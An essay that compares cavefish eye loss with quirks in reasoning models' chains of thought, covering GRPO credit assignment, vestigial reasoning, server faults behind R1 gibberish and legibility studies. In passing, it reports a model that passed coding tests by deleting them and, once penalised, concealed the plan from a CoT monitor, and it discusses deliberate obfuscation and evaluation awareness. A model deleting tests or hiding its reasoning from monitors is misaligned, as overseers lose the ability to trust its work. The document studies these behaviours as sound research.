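*Astyanax mexicanus* is a small fish that lives in rivers and caves in Mexico. The river fish have eyes and dark pigment. The cavefish are usually pale, and as adults the most extreme of them have only a remnant of each eye, sunk into the socket under the skin. The two forms can still interbreed, so biologists can cross them and study how the offspring inherit the differences.

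The remnant of a cavefish's eye is a vestige whatever caused it, but biologists dispute why the fish lost their eyes. Darwin couldn't imagine how a useless eye would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed the loss to disuse. In the modern version of this idea, damaging mutations spread by genetic drift once the eyes no longer mattered. Alternatively, selection may have favoured fish with smaller eyes because eyes use too much energy, which would make the reduction an adaptation. Or selection may have favoured something else, such as a better sense of taste, through genes that also shrank the eyes, which would make the reduction a by-product.

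Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007), in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus*, crossed fish from the Pachón cave with river fish, then bred the hybrids with each other to produce 539 grandchildren. Each grandchild inherited a different mixture of cave and river DNA, so the researchers could compare the fish's bodies with their DNA to locate regions of the genome that affected each trait. They found 12 regions that affected the size of the eye or lens, and the cave version made it smaller in all 12. They also found 13 regions that affected the number of pigment cells, and the cave version reduced the number in eight and increased it in five.

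Protas and colleagues argue that selection against eyes would consistently favour gene versions that shrink them, whereas drift should also spread some that enlarge them. They conclude that eyes shrank mainly because of selection. They attribute the loss of pigment to drift or to side effects of other genes, because strong selection against pigment would probably not have left five cave versions that increase it.

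Culver and colleagues object that the direction of the effects may simply reflect the kinds of mutation that occur. If half of all mutations that affect eye size make the eye smaller, drift would produce 12 reductions out of 12 in about one in 4,000 cases. But an eye is probably much easier to damage than to enlarge. If 95% of the mutations make it smaller, drift would produce 12 out of 12 more than half the time.

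The pigment results are a partial answer to this. Mutations presumably also damage pigment more often than they increase it, yet five of the 13 cave versions increased it. But the two traits aren't entirely separate. In the same hybrids, fish with smaller eyes tended to have slightly more pigment cells in three of the four places where the researchers counted them, and *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* links the extra pigment to vision loss. Some of the five versions may therefore increase pigment because they reduce the eyes, which would make pigment a poor guide to what drift looks like.

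The case for selection is stronger because eyes use a lot of energy. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated the energy needed to run the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision. Vision took 15% of the energy a one-gram river fish used at rest, but only 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain were smaller relative to its body. Protas and colleagues note that a vertebrate's retina consumes about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light, so living in darkness doesn't reduce the energy eyes need.

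This saving matters only if food is hard to get. Charles Breder, who studied the caves in the 1940s, doubted that the fish were short of food, though Culver and colleagues reply that darkness makes any food harder to find. Cavefish also don't save much on building eyes, because their embryos start to grow fairly normal ones, which then degenerate. In *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, Rétaux and Casane (2013) suggest that an embryo that skipped this stage would probably die, because the cells that will form the retina begin intermingled with those that will form the front of the brain. So any saving must come from not maintaining the eyes afterwards.

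Another way to test drift is to ask whether there has been enough time for it. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the probability that mutations with no effect on fitness have completely replaced the working version of a gene after *t* generations:

P = 1 − (4Nu + 1)e^(−ut)

Here *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding fish, and *u* is the rate at which new damaging mutations appear in the gene. They suggest values of about 200 for *N* and one in 100,000 for *u*, and cite an estimate that cave and river fish separated at least 161,000 generations ago. With these figures, P is about 80%. Drift could easily have ruined a typical eye gene in that time if the cave had been completely isolated.

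But river fish keep entering the caves and bringing working eye genes with them. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* puts the rate at between one immigrant per 10,000 fish and one per 100 in each generation. In its mathematical model, a blindness gene becomes the more common version only if selection for it is about 48 times as strong as immigration, which means an advantage of between 0.5% and 50%. The lower figure is quite believable for an animal saving 5% to 15% of its resting energy, but the upper one would require extraordinary selection. Drift alone is a poor explanation unless the caves were cut off for long periods. *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* also reports that genes connected with the lost traits show signs of selection in cavefish but not in river fish.

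None of this establishes whether selection acted on the eyes themselves. The main evidence that eye loss was a side effect involves Hedgehog, a family of genes whose signals help organise a growing embryo. Rétaux and Casane describe experiments in which Yamamoto and Jeffery moved lenses between embryos. A river fish's lens rescued the eye of a cavefish, and a cavefish's lens made a river fish's eye degenerate, so the death of the lens triggers the loss of the rest of the eye. Hedgehog signals cover a wider area in cavefish embryos than in river fish embryos. When the researchers raised the signal in river fish, their lenses died and their eyes degenerated. The wider signal also gives cavefish larger jaws and more taste buds. Selection for better feeding could therefore have shrunk the eyes even if having eyes was no disadvantage.

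These experiments show that Hedgehog signals can have both effects. They don't show that selection for feeding caused the loss of eyes in the wild, and the crosses provide some evidence that it wasn't the only cause. Only six of the 12 genetic regions that affected eye size overlapped with regions that affected jaws, teeth or taste buds, and the other six accounted for more of the inherited variation in eye size. None of the 12 contained the Hedgehog genes, though Rétaux and Casane suggest that a gene controlling Hedgehog might be responsible. Hybrids with small eyes had barely more taste buds than the others, but Culver and colleagues cite another study of hybrids that did find a relationship.

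A similar argument concerns the tendency of many cavefish to swim towards vibrations in the water, which helps them find food in the dark. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* reports that two regions of the genome affect both this behaviour and eye size, and proposes that selection for the behaviour helped to shrink the eyes. Borowsky (2013), who had also worked on the earlier crosses, replied in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish* that this doesn't establish that one gene has both effects. Each region is large enough to contain many genes, so one gene could affect the behaviour and a neighbouring gene could affect eye size.

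Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, removed the lenses from the eyes of young river fish and had the fish compete for prey in the dark. They found that eye loss was not the main reason young cavefish are better hunters. Hybrids with smaller eyes had no advantage either, which counts against the idea that the genes for small eyes also improve hunting. But the fish were less than a month old, and taste or the response to vibrations might matter more in adults. The experiment also couldn't test whether smaller eyes had once saved energy.

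The best evidence for a side effect comes from pigment loss in cavefish. Some cave populations are albino because of damage to a gene called *oca2*. When researchers disabled this gene in river fish, the fish lost their pigment and also slept less. Culver and colleagues report signs that selection favoured the damaged gene in several caves. It may have done so because less sleep left more time for feeding, with albinism as a side effect, though nobody had shown that sleeping less helps a fish in a cave.

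Drift probably did contribute to the loss of the eyes, but later. A cavefish with a transplanted lens grows a fairly normal-looking eye but apparently can't see. Its light-detecting cells don't form properly, and mutations have built up in its genes for light-sensitive proteins. Rétaux and Casane suggest that selection favoured some of the first mutations that shrank the eye. Once the fish were blind, further mutations that damaged the visual system didn't affect their survival, so drift could spread them.

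## What plays the part of selection in a trained model

Outcome-based RL has a counterpart to each of the three ingredients of natural selection. Variation comes from sampling. Software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model that answers one question 16 times writes 16 different responses. Selection comes from the reward. Inheritance comes from the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities. Each update changes the weights, and the model writes its next responses with the new ones. In this comparison, a response is like an animal and the model is like the gene pool.

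Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied this process in small models in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Each question was a string of 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the answer was their product. A quarter of the pretraining examples worked out the product one number at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the models wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time. Their overall accuracy was consistent with always being right when they wrote out the steps and being right half the time when they didn't.

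Suppose training now just imitates the correct responses. Out of 100 responses, 25 contain the steps and are right, and 75 are guesses, of which about 37 are right. So 40% of the correct responses contain the steps. If the model learns to write the steps 40% of the time, the next round raises the figure to 57%, and the one after that to 73%. In the experiments, RL quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%, and the model's preferred response grew from one number to 50. Training made written steps common in these models because they led to right answers, so the steps are an adaptation.

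Both accounts of function apply to trained models. A feature of a CoT has a selected function if training made it more common or preserved it because one of its effects raised the reward. It has a causal role if it contributes to what the finished model can do. Reward takes the place of reproductive success, and what earns reward can differ from what the developers wanted. For example, if a model can pass a coding test by deleting the test, training can select for deleting tests.

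### The GRPO update

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it had introduced in an earlier paper on mathematical models. "Policy" is the RL term for the model's probabilities. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and response *i* receives a reward R_i. The software then calculates how much better or worse than the group each response did, which is called its advantage:

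A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right, none is better than average and the group has no effect on the model.

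In its simplest form, the update adds up the following term for every token in every response:

A_i × ∇ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability the model assigned to the token, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. The update pushes up the probability of tokens in above-average responses and pushes down the probability of tokens in below-average ones. *FIPO* (2026) criticises GRPO for giving all tokens in a response equal credit, regardless of what each one contributed.

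The full method maximises a slightly more complicated quantity:

J = average over responses of (1/L_i) Σ_t min[ρ_t A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β × D_KL

L_i is the number of tokens in the response, and ρ_t is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε in one round, where ε is often 0.2. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model, though some later versions of the method drop it.

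### The case for reinforced accidents

1a3orn's "spandrel" explanation starts from this equal credit. An athlete who wins several big games in red socks may keep wearing them, though the socks did nothing. Similarly, a model may reason well about a hard problem, happen to repeat a word, and still get the right answer. 1a3orn argues that the update makes both the good reasoning and the repetition more likely, so the model repeats words again the next time it reasons well.

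Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes a similar argument. Biddulph used to assume that RL would make every token in a CoT useful, but now thinks it reinforces whatever correlated with reward, whether or not it caused the reward. When a CoT looks strange, Biddulph therefore recommends asking, "why did traces like this correlate with high reward during training?"

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* goes further and predicts that strange words will receive stronger and stronger reinforcement, because a successful model earns more reward as training goes on. This reasoning doesn't work for GRPO, because the advantage depends on how a response compares with its group. When 15 of 16 responses are right, each right response has an advantage of only 0.26, compared with 1.73 when four are right.

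The argument about stumbles is harder to dismiss, but it leaves out the cases where the model stumbles and fails, and those where it succeeds without stumbling.

### A useless token gets no push on average

Suppose that at some point in a response, the model has a 10% chance of stumbling, and an 80% chance of getting the right answer whether or not it stumbles. Of 1,000 responses that reach this point, 100 contain the stumble. 80 of those are right, and so are 720 of the other 900. So the stumble appears in 10% of the right responses and 10% of the wrong ones, and a right answer is no evidence that the stumble helped.

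The stumble doesn't become more likely on average, even though it gets 80 pushes up and only 20 down. The clean continuation also gets more pushes up than down, and the two probabilities have to add up to 100%. The model calculates the probability of stumbling from an internal score. If the average advantage at this point is A, each stumble raises that score in proportion to 0.9A, and each clean continuation lowers it in proportion to 0.1A. Stumbles happen 10% of the time and clean continuations 90%, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.9A − 0.9 × 0.1A = 0.

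The same is true with any number of possible tokens. Let *h* be the text so far and *a* the next token. If the expected advantage is the same number B whichever token comes next, the expected update from this position is:

Σ_a π(a|h) × B × ∇ log π(a|h) = B Σ_a ∇π(a|h) = B ∇ Σ_a π(a|h) = B ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the last because probabilities add up to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use this identity to prove that subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the update. The identity also applies to tokens that don't affect the reward.

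The condition is that the token makes no difference *given the text before it*. Across all of a model's responses, stumbles may correlate with success because they tend to follow good reasoning. But the update compares a stumble with what else the model could have written at the same point, after the same good reasoning, so a correlation with reward is not enough to make a useless token spread.

When the choice matters, the average push on the score is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), where p is the probability of stumbling, and r₁ and r₀ are the expected advantages with and without a stumble. A stumble that derails the reasoning lowers r₁ below r₀, so training selects against it.

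### How useless text can spread anyway

This result is an average, but a real training run samples only some of the possible responses. If one response in a group of 16 contains a stumble and happens to be right, the stumble becomes more likely. Later groups may or may not reverse the change. This is the closest thing in training to genetic drift. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides each token's update into a part due to that token and a part due to all the other tokens in the response. For a token with little influence on the answer, the second part is mostly noise, and in a long response it can be far larger than the first.

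Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that low-probability tokens have a disproportionate influence on training updates. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, focused on tokens that the model had given a low probability at points where it was confident about what should come next. These made up about 0.01% of all tokens. Ignoring them in correct responses made training more stable, and the models did better on six sets of maths problems than with three other methods.

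These results suggest that accidents can disturb training, but they don't show that useless tokens rise on average. Some of the tokens STAPO removes aren't neutral, because they are errors that mislead the reasoning. STAPO also skips only the updates that would make odd tokens more likely and keeps the ones that make them less likely, which amounts to selecting against them.

Random rewards give a cleaner test because no token can affect a reward decided by a coin flip. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small downloadable model, on random rewards, and its habits still changed. The model concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer continuations when they used clipping, and spread it more widely when they didn't. Repeated runs produced different accuracy curves, and on a harder set of problems accuracy rose and fell with little lasting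 improvement.

The derivation above leaves out clipping, which could favour habits that were already common. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops it, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. In an earlier experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations, and the dispute isn't settled: clipping amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, the model had seen the benchmark before, or strong models tend to benefit even from random rewards. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping correction was at most about a seventeenth of the size of the main term, too small to have taught the model anything.

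Dividing by response length introduces another bias. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a penalty of 0.00058 when the response has 1,000 tokens, but only half that when it has 2,000. So when the model will probably fail, training reinforces padding that changes only the length. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this bias helps to explain why responses grow so long during training. When they removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses became much shorter. The padding doesn't help solve problems, but training selects it because it dilutes the penalty.

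Training can also reinforce a useless feature through shared weights. Even when the update from one position is zero, updates from other positions can change the probabilities there, because every position uses the same weights. If repeating a phrase helps a model keep track of a long equation, rewarding the repetition there may also make the model repeat itself where repetition does nothing. The useless repetition would then be a by-product of the useful repetition, as eye loss in cavefish may be a by-product of selection for better feeding.

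Finally, a stumble can become more common just because the text that leads to it becomes more common. Suppose a model stumbles after 10% of its good reasoning and 2% of its bad reasoning. Before training, 30% of its responses contain good reasoning, so it stumbles in 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% of them. If training raises the share to 90%, the rate becomes 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. Stumbles have more than doubled, though the model is no more likely than before to stumble after either kind of reasoning.

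This last route can't raise the overall rate above 10% unless one of the two underlying rates changes. Researchers can easily check for it by giving the same piece of reasoning to the model before and after training and comparing how likely each version is to stumble next.

Meta's developers report that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in RL, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". They were describing the training of their Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, in a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's essay. The early decline looks like ordinary selection. The explanation for the later increase is incomplete, because RL should also make unsuccessful gibberish less likely. Noise, shared weights or more frequent lead-in text could account for the rest, or some of the gibberish may have become useful.

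### How a vestige forms

Biddulph uses "vestigial" for any pattern that once correlated with reward and serves no purpose now. That includes stumbles that never helped, which biologists would call by-products. But Biddulph also describes how a true vestige could form even if training never reinforced useless text.

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right when it writes out a certain step and 50% when it doesn't. A reward for right answers then strongly favors writing the step, and the step becomes common. Meanwhile, the model also gets better at doing the step internally, in the calculation that produces its answer. As its success rate without the written step rises to 70%, the reward favors writing the step less. When that rate reaches 90%, the model does equally well with or without the written step, so the reward no longer favors writing it. If the model is writing the step in 85%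 of its responses by then, the reward creates no pressure to drop it.

Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. How often the model ends up writing out a step depends on how often it did so at the start and how hard the step is to do internally. In a simple loan-approval task that Biddulph discusses, the trained model made mostly the same decisions when it had to answer without a CoT.

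Cavefish save energy by losing their eyes, but a model gains nothing in training by dropping an unnecessary sentence unless the developers penalise length or the response runs into a limit. One commenter on Biddulph's essay doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive training with a strong length penalty. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, but warned that it might also encourage models to hide more meaning in fewer words. Without a penalty, a vestige should fade only by chance or as a side effect of other changes.

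Vestiges are easy to confuse with features that have acquired a new use. OpenAI trained a model on programming problems that it could pass by deleting the tests. When the model was rewarded only for passing, it openly planned the deletion in a short CoT. When OpenAI added a penalty for mentioning such plans, the model wrote a long attempt at the problem and ended with a vague hint, "or test adapted to behavior". Biddulph first thought the long attempt was for the monitor's benefit, but later decided it was left over from when the model had really tried to solve the problems.

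Both readings are plausible. The attempt is a vestige if a response without it would have been just as likely to escape the penalty. But if the attempt made the monitor less suspicious, it was earning reward and had a new selected function. Checking whether the model can still delete the tests without the attempt wouldn't show which reading is right, because the attempt may affect the monitor rather than the deletion. Biddulph calls the account speculative and suggests studying how the CoTs changed during training.

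*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports the view that, more generally, rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that a CoT affects them. Supervised learning before RL led to CoTs that mattered more to the answer, so the effect of RL also depends on the habits a model had before it.

### Six explanations and what they predict

1a3orn's six explanations for strange text don't all belong to one biological category, and some could belong to more than one.

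| Explanation | Category | 1a3orn's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The model develops a more efficient language | Adaptation, or exaptation of ordinary words | Word frequencies follow the pattern of human languages. Removing the new terms badly hurts performance. |
| Spandrel: useless text accompanies success | By-product | Removal hurts slightly or not at all. The tokens may have unusually little causal connection with the rest. |
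| Context refresh: filler gets the model out of a rut | Adaptation, or exaptation if the filler began as an accident | The text comes in large blocks. Removal hurts somewhat, or makes it less likely that any of several attempts succeeds. Models with tools probably write less of it. |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Adaptation, if training rewarded concealment | Strange text is more common when humans are likely to check. Models trained only on maths write less of it. |
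| Natural drift | Chance, so none of the four | Penalising strange language costs no performance. |
| Learned routines conflict | By-product | Strange text appears on unusual questions, such as those combining two hard topics. It doesn't increase much during training. |

The frequency pattern in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. In human languages, a word's frequency falls regularly with its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the tenth. 1a3orn expects any real language to follow this law, whereas filler need not.

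1a3orn thinks obfuscation is unlikely unless training acts on the contents of the CoT, and notes that o3's strange words are not limited to situations where humans might be checking. Even if a model did hide its reasoning on purpose, "adaptation" might be the wrong word. A model could work out for itself that concealment would be useful, without training ever having rewarded it, and the biological categories don't cover behavior that is planned in this way.

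1a3orn also charts the explanations by whether the strange text is useful and whether it is a form of thought. Most discussion assumes it is both, and 1a3orn thinks the other possibilities deserve more attention. But these two questions, like the predictions about removal, are about the text as it is now, so the answers can't show why it first became common.

The spandrel and context-refresh explanations are both compatible with a small loss of performance after removal. Jozdien, a researcher who commented on the essay, thinks strange tokens might help in a way unrelated to their meaning, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it answers. Jozdien would expect removal to do a little harm, but points out that it could also do harm by giving the model text unlike what it normally writes.

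Drift should be stronger under some training methods than others. One reader objected that the penalty for moving away from the reference copy makes drift unlikely, but some methods have no such penalty. The same reader remarked that the penalty could itself preserve useless habits. For example, a program that has learned to land a simulated spacecraft may still fire its rockets at random after touchdown, because this keeps it close to how it behaved before training.

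### Where training differs from evolution

Training is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild, because developers can remove traits they notice and dislike. A company can train a model to stop a strange habit, as DeepSeek did with language mixing, so the absence of a quirk may only show that somebody disliked it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that developers can change specific, easily noticed behaviours without much difficulty by creating training data that contradicts them. General attitudes may be harder to change. If so, conspicuous quirks such as repeated words should disappear first, and subtle changes in what words mean could last longer.

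Midtraining often passes reasoning from one model to another, a practice called distillation. Forethought describes companies selecting reasoning from successful RL runs for this. Distillation is more like a bacterium picking up DNA from an unrelated neighbour than an animal inheriting genes from its parents. The new model may acquire a quirk that had a function only in the old model, or that never had a function.

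Training a new model on only the successful responses can make a useless quirk more common in a single step. Suppose that, in the stumbling example, good reasoning always leads to the right answer and bad reasoning never does. Before training, the model stumbles in 4.4% of all its responses but in 10% of the correct ones. A new model trained to imitate only the correct responses will stumble about 10% of the time. Filtering also doesn't always stop a new model from inheriting a trait. Forethought cites experiments in which one model picked up another's intentions from its text, even though the researchers had removed every case in which the other model acted on them.

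The third difference is that developers can save a model at any stage and train it again from there, which biologists can't do with a cavefish's ancestors. Tsilivis and colleagues started RL from three different points in pretraining. When they started too early, the responses still grew longer, but the model sometimes failed to learn the task. *CWM* (2025), the paper on Meta's Code World Model, announces the release of checkpoints saved after midtraining, supervised training and RL, so outsiders can compare the stages.

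The zero-push result suggests a test, though repeating a large training run is expensive. Researchers could restart RL several times from one checkpoint, changing only the random sampling, and measure how often the model repeats a word after the same lead-in text. If the repetition is useless and only noise affects its rate, the rate should rise in some runs and fall in others. If it rises in nearly all of them, chance is a poor explanation. The repetition may instead be earning reward, a bias in the loss may favour it, or it may be a side effect of something else that training selects.

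## Comparative evidence: the same quirk across models, tasks and servers

Anyone can download R1, but running it takes expensive hardware, so most researchers pay a company to run it for them. If the company sets up its servers badly, the CoT can contain nonsense that R1 wouldn't write on a working server and that its training doesn't explain. Researchers therefore have to rule out a server fault before asking whether a strange passage is an adaptation or a by-product.

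### A quirk that vanished on another server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models. (Jose is Jozdien, who commented on 1a3orn's essay.) R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote chains of thought full of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent final answers. The chains of thought from Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility also fell as the questions got harder.

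For the R1 experiment, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and made the questions harder by removing the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times. GPT-4o then scored every CoT for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1's CoTs averaged 4.30, and Jose reported that 29.4% of them scored above 7. One of them contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

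Jose also tested whether models needed the illegible text. When he cut their reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made them answer from what remained, accuracy fell by 53%. He took this as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to the answer. But the cut also removed any legible reasoning that came after it, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer with long experience of using R1, questioned the R1 results. nostalgebraist wrote that R1's reasoning on GPQA questions is usually long but fluent, and that Jose's examples looked more like R1's output on a badly configured server, where an almost random mixture of words can appear in ordinary answers too.

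Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies running the model, and it had sent all of these requests to one company, Targon. nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code but used a different company, Novita.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| CoTs scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
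| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita CoTs scored above 5. In the three that scored exactly 5, GPT-4o mostly flagged convoluted chemical names and repetition. The table gives a lower figure for Targon than the published 29.4% because nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that number from Jose's files, but both figures are far above zero.

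The accuracy figures also point to Targon as the faulty server. On the questions where Targon's CoTs had averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That comparison focuses on Targon's worst runs, so it overstates the general difference between the servers, but Novita was also more accurate across all the questions. Both companies seem to have used weights rounded to eight bits, so rounding alone can't explain the difference. nostalgebraist couldn't check either company against DeepSeek's own servers, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there, so it's still possible that Targon was running R1 faithfully and Novita had the altered version.

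Jose found that the final answers were coherent, which a server fault still doesn't easily explain, because it should garble them as well as the reasoning. Errors may take thousands of tokens to build up, in which case a short answer would end before they did, but the rerun didn't test this.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper doesn't support some of its claims. He said he should have tested the accuracy of different providers instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Others had also told him that GPT-4o gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

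He still thinks there is some evidence that models get some use out of illegible text. He also thinks his results for Alibaba's models may depend less on the provider, though he isn't confident of that. He points out that illegible reasoning could help a model, but less than clear reasoning would. In another of his experiments, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, more legible CoTs were barely more accurate overall, although they did noticeably better or worse on many individual questions. nostalgebraist accepts the distinction between helping less and not helping, and suspects that Targon's gibberish didn't help at all, but hadn't tested that.

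*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in downloadable models, as well as the limits of using a language model to detect it. Its author told Jose that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be marking down Chinese words that made sense in context. A single illegibility score can therefore combine gibberish, language mixing and tedious chemistry, which may have different explanations.

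A bad server doesn't explain every quirk. OpenAI runs o3 itself and supplied the transcripts that contain "marinade" and "overshadow", and DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages while training it.

### The same model on different tasks

In OpenAI and Apollo's joint study of scheming, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. Such odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA science questions than when it took tests designed to reveal deception. If o3 used them to hide its reasoning from people, we would expect to find them mostly where it had something to hide.

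A model has no obvious reason to conceal its thoughts about a chemistry problem, so odd wording there counts against deliberate obfuscation, one of 1a3orn's six explanations. It doesn't rule obfuscation out, because training could have rewarded concealment in a few situations and the habit could have spread to others through the shared weights. Even then, the word "overshadow" in a particular CoT would be poor evidence that the model was hiding something there.

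The science questions are less useful for separating the other explanations. Their difficulty might produce more strange text because the model uses filler when it gets stuck, because learned routines conflict, or because a useless habit accompanies difficult reasoning. Comparing hard and easy questions on the same subject would help. 1a3orn has suggested that "overshadow" scattered through simple arithmetic would look more like filler than the same word in an alignment test.

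The use of other words in OpenAI's models depends much more on the topic. While evaluating GPT-5, METR noticed that the model used "Redwood", from the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. OpenAI then counted the word in five tests for scheming and found that it appeared even more often than "OpenAI". Its use varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. It also appeared in scenarios about drug quality and mine safety, mostly when the model was recalling similar tasks, which it may have made up.

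A word that appears mainly with one topic probably has a meaning, even if a vague one. "Overshadow" appears both in chemistry and in deception tests, as we would expect if it had lost its meaning in these passages or never had one there. This supports the distinction OpenAI's researchers drew, from reading transcripts, between words whose meaning has shifted, such as "watchers", and words repeated in degenerate reasoning.

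Comparisons like these are rough, because a chemistry question differs from a deception test in many ways. OpenAI made a cleaner comparison with two tests that differed in one detail. In the first, the model was told that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its deployment, and in the second, that scoring below the threshold would. During part of o3's training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly in the first test but not in the second. The model was told in both tests that it was in an evaluation, so that can't explain the difference. A researcher could test odd words the same way, by giving a model the same chemistry question with and without a note that someone will read its reasoning.

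For language mixing, the comparison across tasks is more systematic. Wang and colleagues used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and made them harder by increasing the number of people from two to eight. Software identified the language of each line of a CoT, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of lines in language *k*. Entropy is zero if every line is in one language, and it rises as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. Entropy mostly rose with the number of people in the puzzle. It also rose with the school level of the questions. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, it was 0.11 in elementary maths, 0.32 in high-school maths and 0.39 in college maths.

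Mixing was also more common in science and maths than in the humanities and social sciences, even though the models weren't clearly less accurate in science and maths. The way mixing was measured may explain part of this difference. The software labels a line "unknown" if it can't identify the language with confidence, which often happens when the line is mostly symbols. If those lines count as another language, equations alone would make a maths CoT look more mixed.

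If models really do switch languages more on harder problems, switching may help them solve those problems, or a model struggling with a hard problem may lose track of which language it should be using. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so adding more subjects or harder puzzles wouldn't decide between them.

### Different families of models

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning of five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each CoT from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A CoT entirely in a different language from the question also got 0. As a percentage of the maximum, the average score was 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 99.7% for GPT-OSS, 99.2% for R1 and 97.3% for Qwen3.

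No CoT scored below 2. The grader described the worst as circular or convoluted, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The high scores probably weren't due to a lenient grader. In an earlier test, it gave at most about half the maximum score to CoTs the researchers had deliberately spoiled, including some rewritten in the style of the strange transcripts from OpenAI and Apollo's study.

R1's near-perfect score fits nostalgebraist's rerun much better than Jose's original figures. But Emmons and colleagues scored only the CoTs that led to correct answers, because a confused model can write worse reasoning on questions it fails. That filter would have removed 42 of the 60 most illegible CoTs in Jose's Targon data, so a high score after filtering can't show that a model never writes gibberish. Small differences between models also mean little, because the scores depend on the grader. When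 Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the CoTs, R1 fell to 97.8% and Qwen3 to 93.6%.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of the stronger model's chain of thought and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The study used about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 downloadable models.

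GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models, was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh on this measure, while R1 came third. DeepMind's grader had rated both almost perfectly legible. These results are compatible because a short CoT can be clear in every sentence and still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs, so usefulness to a weaker reader is a different trait from readability. It also seems to be a fairly stable trait of each model, since the ranking of the 12 barely depended on which small model did the reading.

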